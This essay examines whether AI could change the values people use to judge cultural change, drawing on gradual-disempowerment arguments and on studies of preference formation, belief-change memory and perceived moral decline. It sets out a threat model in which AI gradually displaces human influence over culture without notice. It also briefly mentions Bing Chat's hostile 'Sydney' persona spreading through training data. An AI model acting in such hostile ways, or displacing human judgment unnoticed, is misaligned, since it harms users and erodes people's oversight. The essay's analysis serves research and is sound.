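# Whether culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, and what this means for detecting value drift caused by AI

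## What does it mean that culture shapes the standards by which it is judged?

People learn much of what they value from parents, schools, religions, friends, books and films, including what a good life looks like, what is shameful and what is worth complaining about. They then use those values to judge the culture that taught them. This circularity is old, and people are usually comfortable with it. It has become a subject in AI governance because AI systems now write, recommend, advise and converse on a scale that could alter what people learn. If this also changed the standards people judge by, a population could become content with a culture its earlier members would have hated. Nobody would protest, so the lack of complaints would not show whether the change was good.

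In a hypothetical town, 70% of residents would take a personal dilemma, such as whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague, to another person rather than an AI. Twenty years later, 40% would. Nobody decided on this change, and at an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, it was slow enough that no single year stood out. At the end, most residents approve of how things are. Their approval may not settle whether the town has lost something, because the same twenty years that changed their habits may also have changed what they would count as a loss.

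### The terms

Culture means the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people learn from one another. *What is cultural evolution*, by the Cultural Evolution Society, counts as culture any information people get from one another by watching, imitating, talking or being taught, but not what they inherit genetically. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists desires and values among cultural traits, alongside skills and artefacts. Some of the standards people use to judge culture are therefore part of culture by definition, and it is trivial that culture supplies those. The claim worth arguing about is the causal one that a change in one part of a culture, such as who gives advice, alters the standards people use to judge that change.

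A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows by what they choose or say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference can change because of a change in beliefs, values, tastes, or some mixture of these. A resident of the town who now turns to an AI for advice may have the same values as before, but believe that the AI's advice has improved or that her friends have less time than they used to.

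A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many options. In the best-known psychological account, *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) says that values apply across situations, while attitudes and norms usually concern particular ones, and that each person ranks their values by importance. He identifies ten broad values, including benevolence, security, tradition and self-direction, and thinks they are probably universal. If he is right, a change of values in the town would look more like a change in ranking, such as self-direction rising above benevolence, than the arrival of a new value. Schwartz also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value and damage another. If a value fell in someone's ranking without ever causing such a conflict, they might not notice.

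People also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. A resident may like asking the AI and still wish she preferred to ring her brother. She can use that wish to criticise her own habits, but the wish may change too.

Value drift is a slow change in the values of a person or population that nobody decided on. The term leaves open whether the change is bad. Psychologists who study chatbots use "drift" in a more loaded sense. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) define it as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state the system would not typically reach on its own. They mostly mean changes in beliefs, confidence and habits of checking, and they think such drift reduces people's agency. These claims about drift may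 be true, but they are better treated as findings than as parts of the definition, since whether people notice is one of the things in dispute.

The baseline for measuring change can be either the earlier state or what would have happened without AI, and the two can give very different answers. If the town's figure fell from 70% to 40% but would have fallen to 60% anyway, AI accounts for 20 of the 30 points. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also change on their own, through generational change and sudden shifts in circumstances. It also warns that assistants tuned to people's past preferences could hold them to old values and slow this change. AI might therefore have been influencing a town even if its figure stayed at 70% for twenty years.

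### From a footnote to the "reflexivity problem"

Philosophers of technology encountered this problem before AI researchers did. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) began with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society can easily steer a technology early on, before anyone knows its effects, but can hardly steer it once the effects are widely known. They added that the technology may meanwhile change the values people will use to evaluate it. They examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, in which people worked out new meanings of privacy.

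For AI, much of the recent discussion goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them in these systems, without a sudden takeover or a plot. People exert some of this influence deliberately, as when they vote or boycott, but on this view more of it comes from the systems' need for human work and thought. Without that need, the systems can drift away from what people want.

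Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, much as organisms do. Some, such as a recipe, a currency or a way of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Both kinds needed human hosts, and a practice that badly damaged its hosts tended to vanish when their community lost out to others. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become.

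Earlier media left that limit in place. The printing press changed how culture spread, the video camera changed how people made it, and web analytics changed how they tracked it, but all of these still depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. Once AI systems write, pass on and select material, cultural variants may spread because they suit those systems. They give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users publicised it, the publicity became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. They acknowledge that the harm was small. They also expect AI to speed up cultural change, which would leave societies less time to learn which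 new patterns are dangerous.

The old host limit was a brutal safeguard: ruinous customs disappeared along with the community that held them. It worked whether or not people were content or recognised the harm. If people's objections are an unreliable check because culture shapes them, this limit matters more, and AI might remove it. This seems the best reason to think AI makes the circle more dangerous than it was, since almost everything else in the argument would also apply to print or compulsory schooling.

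Kulveit and colleagues write in a footnote that culture is trickier to analyse than the economy because it shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. Many past cultures would have found the modern Western attachment to individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They nevertheless maintain that one can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. The concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because elsewhere they define the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. By that measure, a culture can do well either by giving people what they want or by changing their wants to match what it provides. In their conclusion, they also allow that gradual disempowerment could cause harms people cannot easily recognise in advance.

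Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper, puts the footnote at the centre. People notice when they cannot find work, Sahoo argues, and they notice when their votes stop counting. Cultural disempowerment is different because it is "self-concealing". Culture forms the preferences people use to evaluate culture, so a shift driven by AI "presents itself as a change in what humans want", and the feeling of loss that would make people resist may never come. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem. It follows, in Sahoo's view, that public comment, consumer boycotts and elections are insufficient, and that rules have to be in place before the change happens. (An index of human influence on culture and a set of citizens' assemblies are among the proposals.)

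Sahoo is inconsistent about how strong the claim is. Sahoo writes that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment but cannot recognise cultural disempowerment, then a few lines later writes only that drift "may never" produce a sense of loss. Sahoo also defines "memetic capture" as a process in which AI displaces people from making and contesting culture *and* people can no longer recognise the displacement. This definition excludes any displacement that people notice, so it cannot be evidence that displacements go unnoticed. The only citation for self-concealment is to an earlier paper by Sahoo, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), whose core claim is about institutions. Sahoo argues there that human deliberation comes to look like a drawback next to the speed of AI, until people lack the expertise and standing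 to contest decisions. That would explain why people could not object effectively, but not why they no longer wanted to. For now, the reflexivity problem is an argument rather than an empirical finding.

Two other papers from the summer of 2026 raise much the same worry. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because much of it takes human preferences as given even though AI systems now help form them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the worry to welfare economics. Economists often rely on people's preferences to avoid judging what makes a life good, but this approach seems harder to defend when the system that satisfies a preference also helped produce it.

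### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Culture forms the preferences people use to evaluate their culture.
2. AI changes culture.
3. So AI changes the preferences people use to evaluate that change.
4. So the people affected may feel no loss.
5. So safeguards that wait for complaints may fail.

The steps need quite different kinds of support, and someone could accept the first two and get off there.

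The claim that culture forms evaluative preferences is causal, so it needs evidence that people alike in most respects came to rank things differently because they had different schooling or media. Some authors have held that underlying preferences stay fixed and only appear to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several reasons to doubt this, including models of imitation, parental influence and habit, and the ordinary experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. The evidence must also concern the preferences people use to judge a way of life, so a change in what someone likes to eat is not enough. The size of the effect matters too. If culture determined a tenth of these preferences and temperament the rest, people could still object to their culture on the basis of the many preferences it had not shaped.

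We can observe whether AI changes culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes up the 2023 argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that machines are altering all three basic processes of cultural evolution: the appearance of new variants, their transmission and their selection. The standard example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and human play afterwards became more original and better. We can say with some confidence that AI improved the culture of Go as well as changing it, because the game has winners and losers whatever the players' tastes. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many social systems lack an external reference point of this kind, and friendship in the town certainly lacks one.

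Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that AI changes the standards. AI might alter one region of culture while the standards come from another. For example, it could compose all the background music in shops without changing anyone's idea of a good friend. To conclude that AI changes the standards, we need evidence that it is at work in the places where standards form. Conversation is the most plausible of these. Sahoo writes of "participation displacement", in which AI companions, therapists and mentors take over as the partners with whom people develop and contest their values, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues give personal dilemmas as an example of what users already bring to chatbots. This is why the town's figure is about dilemmas and not music. We would still need to show that residents who confide in an AI come to think differently about what friends are for.

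Whether residents feel a loss is a psychological question. For them to feel none, their standards have to change in the same direction as their habits and at nearly the same speed. If habits change faster, there will be years in which residents dislike how they live and can say so. Their higher-order preferences also have to change, and their memories of how things were must not bother them much. The same result can occur without anyone changing their mind, because over twenty years some residents die or leave, and others grow up or move in who may never have held the old standard. Telling these two explanations apart requires questioning the same people repeatedly and checking whether they know that they have changed.

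The last step is about institutions. Elections, boycotts and public comment depend on people who object. Somebody has to bring a case before a court can enforce an existing right, but the town doesn't have to be unhappy. The objectors also don't have to be a majority. Most of the town's residents approve of how things are, but some may not, and a few angry people can take up a council's time for years.

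## How strongly do institutions and media shape what people prefer?

Economists call a preference "endogenous" when the institutions they are studying helped to produce it. For most of the discipline's history, they assumed that preferences came from elsewhere. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, linked this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Such people would already have their wants when they came to the market, but real people's wants may depend on the markets, firms and states they live under. If so, Bowles argued, economists can neither predict a new policy's effects accurately nor evaluate it coherently. His reason was essentially the reflexivity problem, that the policy may change the preferences they meant to judge it by.

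Bowles listed five ways in which economic institutions might change preferences, by affecting how people see a choice, which motives they act on, which norms are worth keeping, what tasks they spend their days on, and how children learn. On tasks, he cited a 1965 experiment in which Breer and Locke had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours, without any mention of family or society. They found that the participants' abstract values on such subjects had changed. Bowles admitted that few of the five ways had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

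He also explained that to show a preference has changed, we have to find it affecting choices outside the setting that produced it. People often behave differently under a new institution just because their incentives have changed. Someone who queues for bread in a planned economy, for example, does so to get bread and has not come to like queuing.

### Forty-five years of East Germany

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist state that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed income, and West Germans did not. After reunification, both lived under the same laws. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared what the two groups then wanted from the state. They said the result could have gone either way, because 45 years of dictatorship might have turned people against state control (quoted in Econlib 2005).

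"Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)" (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that East Germans were more in favour of state intervention than West Germans, especially in the older cohorts, who had lived under Communism longest. The difference remained after the study controlled for economic incentives, which matters because East Germans were poorer on average and so had a selfish reason to like redistribution.

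East Germans' preferences were moving towards those of West Germans, and in the working-paper version Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) calculated that complete convergence would take one to two generations. That now looks optimistic, because *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that a gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed significantly. East Germans born after reunification appear to have learned some of the old preferences from their parents.

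The main doubt is whether East and West Germans were alike to begin with. The regions may have differed before 1945, and until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, people who disliked the Communist state could leave fairly easily, so those who stayed may already have been more in favor of state provision. This could explain part of the gap, but not its narrowing since 1990, which is also evidence that institutions affect preferences.

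The study does not establish how Communism shaped people's preferences. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, NBER's summary of the research, suggests either that schools taught the virtues of Communism or that people simply got used to a large public sector. The second explanation is closer to the worry about value drift because it doesn't require anyone to promote a view deliberately.

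### Whether democracy creates its own supporters

Germany could be a special case, so Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) is useful because it looked for the same pattern in 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, and found that support for democracy grew with experience of it. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* reports that about 8.5 more years of democracy had the same effect on support as the difference between primary and secondary education. Fuchs-Schündeln also says there that autocracies gain support over time in the same way.

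Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2022), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, used a larger sample of around 540,000 people in 113 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2018. They compared age groups within each country that had lived through different amounts of democracy. Twenty more years of democracy raised support for it by about 8% of a standard deviation. If support follows a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the effect roughly equals the difference in support between Hong Kong and mainland China, though this also means those two places differ little on this measure.

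Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether causation runs the other way, with countries becoming democratic because their people already want democracy. Democracy before a person was born had no effect on that person's support for it, and years of democracy had no effect on unrelated attitudes to family and neighbours. They got similar results when they used only the part of democratic experience that regional waves of democratization could predict, and when they studied immigrants. These checks make reverse causation a poor explanation, although countries were not randomly assigned to democracy.

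Almost all of the effect came from successful democracies, meaning those with economic growth, political stability and decent public services. Years spent under an unsuccessful democracy did not increase support. If people simply came to like whatever they lived under, failing democracies would have gained supporters too. This is the study's most useful finding for the reflexivity problem, because people seem to have judged their political system by some standards it did not supply, such as whether the economy grows.

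This also casts doubt on the claim that autocracies gain support in the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that living under a non-democracy, successful or not, does not have a similar effect on attitudes. I would put more weight on their result because they controlled for how well a country was doing in general, which let them separate the effect of good performance from that of exposure alone.

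The East Germans are only a partial counterexample, because they still wanted the state to play its old economic role, which is different from wanting the dictatorship back.

These surveys may also pick up changes in what people believe rather than in what they value. One question asked whether democracy is better than any other form of government despite its problems. Someone who has watched a democracy work for twenty years may agree because of what they have learned about it, even if their values haven't changed.

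### A new textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new school textbooks at different times, and government documents stated what the reform was meant to make students think. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered timing to measure how the textbooks affected students' views. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared the views of those who had just missed the new books with those of the first students to receive them. They then compared this difference with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not yet switched. Because all the students now attended the same university, differences in their later surroundings are unlikely to explain the results.

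The reform often moved attitudes in the direction the government wanted, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed. We would expect this pattern if the books weakly changed some convictions, but also if students at a highly selective university were good at remembering the approved answer. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a survey.

### Giving students news they had not asked for

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) came closest to testing whether people miss what they may have learned not to want. In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They followed 331 of them as a benchmark because these students already used software to get around the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in China. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to such software, which normally cost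 $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

Only 55% of students who received access alone activated it. The offer had probably reached the rest, because 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week. Among students with access alone, active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, led by Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news, and this did not change over time.

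Fewer than 1% of students said they were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it does not explain why students did not bother to read blocked news when they could. Fear is not a good explanation either. Chen and Yang asked some students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and asked others in a way that hid each person's answer. About 69% of the first group and 70% of the second did not completely trust it, so few students seem to have been concealing their distrust.

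Chen and Yang also encouraged some students, chosen at random, to read foreign news over four months. For the first two months they sent newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. For the next two they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool now read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

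The payments stopped in March 2016, but the students were still reading when the trial ended in April 2017. Encouragement had raised reading by 3.4 minutes a week, averaged over everyone with free access, including those who never activated it. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the paper's website. The students also read more when there was more to find out, spending 157% more time on the site than usual in the week the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became public.

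When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew, at an average of $21.50 up front. Fewer than 1% of the control group bought the same tool. But nearly 21% of students who received access without encouragement also intended to keep it, so news was not the only attraction.

The students' political views changed too. On scales from 0 to 10, the encouraged students with access rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower than the other students did, and their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower. They were more likely to think it important to live in a democracy. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, from a base of 21.1%, but no more likely to protest. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students across every outcome, the median encouraged student had moved from the 47th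 percentile to the 55th. They estimated that, for the typical outcome, the treatment changed the minds of about 45% of those who did not already hold the relevant view, which is higher than the comparable figure for the textbook reform.

So these students did not miss the news they could not read, but came to want it after some exposure. It is less clear that they had learned not to want it, because Chen and Yang had no comparison group of similar students who grew up without censorship, and many young people in countries with a free press also ignore foreign news. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, though they could not rule out other explanations, such as habit. If Chen and Yang are right, the students may have valued being well informed all along and had a mistaken belief about where to get information, which is easier to correct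 than a lost value.

The study is also limited because its students were unusually well educated and about 24% of the original sample had dropped out by the final survey, although the dropout rate did not differ by treatment group. Exposure to outside views does not always make people more critical of their government. Chen and Yang mention a 2009 study by Kern and Hainmueller, who found that East Germans became more supportive of their regime after watching West German television.

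### How parents slow things down

Some East German preferences have outlasted East Germany, probably because parents passed them on. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models this process. Parents in the model care about their children but use their own preferences to judge the children's choices, even if the children want something else. This "imperfect empathy" gives every parent a reason to pass on their own preferences. It is also the reflexivity problem within the family, since each generation judges the next by standards it acquired earlier.

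Suppose a share q of the population holds some trait, such as a preference for taking dilemmas to other people. A parent with the trait passes it on directly with probability d, and a parent without it passes on its absence with probability e. A child whose parent fails copies someone at random from the whole population. Children of holders therefore end up with the trait with probability d + (1 - d)q, and children of non-holders with probability (1 - e)q. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the share in the next generation:

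q + q(1 - q)(d - e)

In one generation, the share of people with the trait, q, changes by q(1 - q) times the difference in success between those who have it and those who don't. If 60% of people have the trait, and they succeed 20% of the time while the others succeed 30% of the time, the difference is -0.10. The change is 0.60 × 0.40 × -0.10 = -0.024, so the share falls by 2.4 percentage points, to 57.6%.

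The decline may also stop. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents make less effort to pass on a common trait, because their children will probably pick it up from other people anyway. Parents in a minority can't rely on this, so they try harder. If each group's success rate is half the share of people who *lack* its trait, the rates are initially the 20% and 30% above, but the difference shrinks as the trait becomes rarer and disappears at 50%. The population settles there, with both traits surviving. This fits the evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations, which *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* describes as pervasive.

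In the model, parents' influence cannot explain why the share of people with the trait in the hypothetical town fell from 70% to 40% in less than a generation. Even if every holder failed to pass on the trait and every non-holder succeeded, the share would fall only to 49% in one generation. A faster change requires adults to change their minds, or children to copy something other than a random member of their own population. Mass media can give children something else to copy, and so could an AI system that talks to millions of them. Parents in a large majority would be badly prepared for this, because they had been relying on other people to pass the trait on to their children.

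### The size of the effect

The evidence supports a moderate version of the argument's first step. Institutions and media change what people want from them, but the measured effects fall far short of total control. Twenty years of democracy moves a typical person by a few percentiles, and even the Beijing students, whose views shifted more, moved by only eight. Most of the evidence is about attitudes to governments, so the effects on what people want from a friend or a marriage could be larger or smaller.

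How quickly institutions and media change people's views seems to depend on which views are changing. The students revised theirs within 18 months, perhaps because they were mostly correcting beliefs about the news and the government. Preferences that were shaped slowly are harder to undo. German preferences about the role of the state are taking decades to converge, and parents are still passing on the old ones.

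Both changes were at least partly reversible, but neither reversal happened because people noticed a loss and demanded something back. East Germans' preferences began to converge with West Germans' after their state had collapsed and West German institutions had replaced it. The students started reading foreign news after researchers paid them to. Chen and Yang's simulations suggest that giving every student free access would have raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points, while adding encouragement would have raised it to 98%. In both cases, the alternative already existed elsewhere. If AI changed the same preferences in every country at once, there might be no unaffected country to converge with.

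## Do people notice a slow change in their own values?

Suppose a resident of the town used to take her troubles to her brother and now takes them to an AI. This change could be "invisible" to her in two ways. She may have forgotten that she ever preferred her brother, and psychologists can test how often people forget such things. Or she may remember her old view but think it was foolish. In that case, her standards have changed along with her habits, and we need an argument to decide whether she could still criticise what happened to her.

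### Remembering old opinions

In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on bussing children to schools to achieve racial integration. The students then joined small discussion groups of people who agreed with them, except for one member, who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued hard for the other side. The students tended to move towards that side. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) recounts that the students then remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been.

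Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test with 128 undergraduates who had fairly firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks after stating those views, the students read an article of about 1,900 words arguing for one side. Students were more likely to change their view if the article argued against it. Their memories of their original views were biased towards their current ones, and this bias did not depend on how well they understood the article.

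*Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, a student project by Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), tested whether students who change their views know it but are embarrassed to admit it. The experiment used articles about whether television violence causes real violence. If students were adjusting their memories to match an answer they had just given, they should have remembered their old view better when asked about it before their current one, but they did not. A separate group, who were told their original answers, changed their views less. People seem to like being consistent with a record of their views, so keeping records might slow value drift as well as reveal it.

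Over longer periods, people make similar mistakes. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) describes a 1986 study by Markus, who used interviews with the same parents and children in 1973 and 1982. In 1982, people gave their current positions on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women, and tried to recall their 1973 positions. Their views had been fairly stable, but not as stable as they thought.

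Niemi, Katz and Newman found that about 22% of people in an American panel changed their party allegiance between 1972 and 1976, and 91% of these people said they had not. Of those who had not changed, 96% said so correctly. So out of every 1,000 people, about 220 changed, but only about 20 of them reported it. If the remaining 4% of the non-changers reported a change, that adds about 31 mistaken reports, so most of the people who said they had changed would have been wrong.

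Lowenthal and Loewenstein cite an explanation by the psychologist Ross, who thought that people reconstruct their old opinions rather than retrieve them. They start with their current opinion and adjust it according to how likely they think they are to have changed. Most people assume that their political views are stable, so they adjust very little. When they expect change, they can adjust too much. Many people believe that everyone becomes more conservative with age, which may be why the parents in Markus's study thought they had changed more than their children thought they had, although the two groups did not differ significantly. If Ross is right, people who come to believe that AI is changing their values will probably remember such a change whether or not it happened.

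People also fail to predict changes in their own views. Lowenthal and Loewenstein interviewed 163 Pennsylvania voters in August and October 1996, asking them to rate candidates and issues from 0 to 100 and to estimate the chance that their ratings would move by at least ten points. The voters underestimated both how much their ratings would change and, afterwards, how much they had changed.

Some of these forgotten changes may never have happened. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that with only two interviews, nobody can tell a real change in someone's attitude from random variation in their answers. Surveys that question the same people three to five times suggest that almost all the instability is random. Someone who gave a careless answer in 1972 and said in 1976 that she had always been a Democrat may have been right. This is a serious problem for the party figures, especially since a study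 cited in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that party allegiance did not change over almost four decades. It is less of a problem for the experiments, because the researchers knew which way they had pushed people.

Memory can fail within minutes too. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the page of the questionnaire, a hidden slip of paper came away, which reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

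The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view, according to three raters who did not know the original view. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants noticed more often when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of a 1 or a 9.

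Psychologists call this "choice blindness". Taya, Gupta and colleagues write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains, and Strandberg and colleagues argue that the false beliefs it creates can lastingly change political attitudes. In the park, researchers gave people a false record of their opinions, in what looked like their own handwriting, and many people trusted it. So arguing against your own values does not reliably feel wrong, which makes it less likely that an inner sense would warn people of slow drift. But the experiment did not test slow drift, because nobody's values had drifted.

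### False alarms

People also see declines that may not have happened. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed. Pollsters had put these questions to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and they were no more likely to say this in later years than in earlier ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

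To find out whether morality had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 other survey questions, in which about 4.5 million people described behaviour at the time. For example, people reported whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in line during the past year. The answers barely changed between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past looks better than the present because people hear mostly bad things about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, people should see little or no decline in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. A survey of 387 people confirmed this, and Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) replicated the result with 533 people.

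Scott Alexander disagrees with Mastroianni and Gilbert in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* (Astral Codex Ten). He points out that most of the questions about actual behaviour cover only 2000 to 2015. One of the few older ones asks whether most people can be trusted, and the share who say yes fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert treated this drop as negligible because the survey year explained less than 1% of the variance in the answers. Alexander suspects this statistic makes large changes look small, though he says he isn't sure.

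The arithmetic supports him. If a share p of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is p(1 - p). Halfway through the fall, p is 0.375 and the variance is about 0.234. A steady fall of 15 points, surveyed evenly over the period, contributes 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019, to that variance. This is 0.8% of the total, which matches the figure Alexander found for the trust question. By the same calculation, the year would explain only about 3% of the variance in the hypothetical town's answers, even though the figure fell by 30 points.

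Alexander also objects that the questions about behaviour leave out sex, marriage, religion, patriotism and drugs. An American born in 1940 may have learned that being moral included going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and premarital sex had become normal. She has seen a real decline by the standards she grew up with. If he is right, each generation correctly observes that people no longer live up to its standards, because younger people are trying to live up to different ones.

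Both explanations predict that people will think the decline began around the time they were born, so these surveys can't easily distinguish between them. Alexander thought the original study slightly favored his, because participants rated the period 40 years before their birth marginally lower than the period 20 years before it. Clearer Thinking found the two ratings equivalent, which removes most of that support.

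Either way, the surveys are a problem for the claim that people feel no loss when values drift, because most people say that something has been lost. But Americans have been saying so at about the same rate since 1949, through very different decades, so their complaints are weak evidence that anything has been lost recently. If the town's residents complained that people no longer cared about each other, the council could fairly reply that people always say this.

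More specific complaints deserve more attention. When survey researchers asked Americans about particular groups, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, so people do not report decline whatever the question. Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants thought that people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that the individuals they had known throughout that time had improved. A resident of the town might therefore worry about loneliness in society but notice nothing wrong with her own friendships.

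### Criticising a change you approve of

Now suppose the residents remember that most of them used to take their dilemmas to other people, and they approve of the change. Sahoo worries that the change itself may have produced their approval. Even if it did, they may still be able to criticise it, because people can use a standard they learned from a culture to condemn that culture. Growing up in a failing democracy, for example, was not enough to make citizens support it.

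The political philosopher Michael Walzer described criticism from within, in which critics hold a society to values it already professes. Martin Luther King did this when he asked Americans to honour the promise of equality in their Declaration of Independence. Such criticism works only if some values have changed less than others. If the town's residents came to prefer AI advice but still thought that people should look after their brothers, they could notice that they had stopped contacting their own brothers.

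Over time, though, the remaining values may adjust to fit the new habits. Their names may also stay the same while their meanings change. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's example, people in Los Angeles call traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there is far more of it in 2022. Similarly, the residents may keep ranking friendship above almost everything else but start to count an AI as a friend. Kulveit and colleagues mention that a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends. If a critic then told the residents that they had abandoned friendship, they would sincerely disagree.

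The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Old Folks See Culture Change* (Overcoming Bias) that cultural change is especially shocking to people old enough to remember when their culture taught them different values. In his lifetime, he has seen religion, patriotism and militarism decline, norms against sexist and racist language grow far stronger, and parents become expected to pay much more attention to their children. He says that neither the old values nor the new ones came with detailed justifications, and that people his age had already heard and rejected the arguments now given for the new ones.

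Older people can give evidence that younger people can't about why a society changed its values. If the society changed its mind because it found better arguments, older people should be able to say what those arguments were. If they had heard all of them forty years earlier and weren't persuaded, something else probably caused the change. It could still have been a good change, since people often reject good arguments the first time they hear them.

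But Hanson's explanation of why values change makes his older witnesses less useful. He accepts the standard view in decision theory that a rational agent changes its beliefs but never its deepest values. To fit cultural change into this view, he suggests that what we call our values may be means to something deeper, such as the respect of our associates. We would then adopt whatever values prestigious people promote. If that is true of older people too, most of them will have adopted the new values, and those who still object may do so only because they have different associates.

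People's memories of their past attitudes are also unreliable. Lowenthal and Loewenstein describe a 1984 study by Smith that compared the attitudes people recalled having in 1972 with survey evidence. It found that some people overreported conservative positions and traditional values. Older people don't seem especially sensitive to moral change either. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys, they reported a larger total moral decline than younger people only because they were describing more years. Both groups reported the same rate of decline per year.

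Older people can compare the present with a more distant past. Someone who has lived in the town for twenty years has seen the whole change, even if she noticed nothing in any single year. Asking her whom she used to call when she was in trouble is more useful than asking whether people were better in those days. But nobody would live long enough to witness the whole of a change that took longer than a lifetime.

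Minorities can keep an older standard alive by passing it on, so they don't depend on memory in this way. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents in a minority try harder to pass on their standards than parents in a majority. If a religious community in the town kept taking its dilemmas to elders, everyone else could see what they had given up. But the community might have little influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. They also expect that as AI becomes part of more cultural life, people who refuse to use it will lose more and more social connections. A minority might then shrink even if its members never changed their minds.

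People in other countries can serve the same purpose, as West Germany did for East Germans, and their own institutions support them. Their disapproval shows that people can live differently and gives researchers a comparison, but it doesn't prove that a change was bad, because their own culture shaped them too. A worldwide change would damage this source of criticism most, and Hanson thinks national cultures are already merging into a global one, especially among elites.

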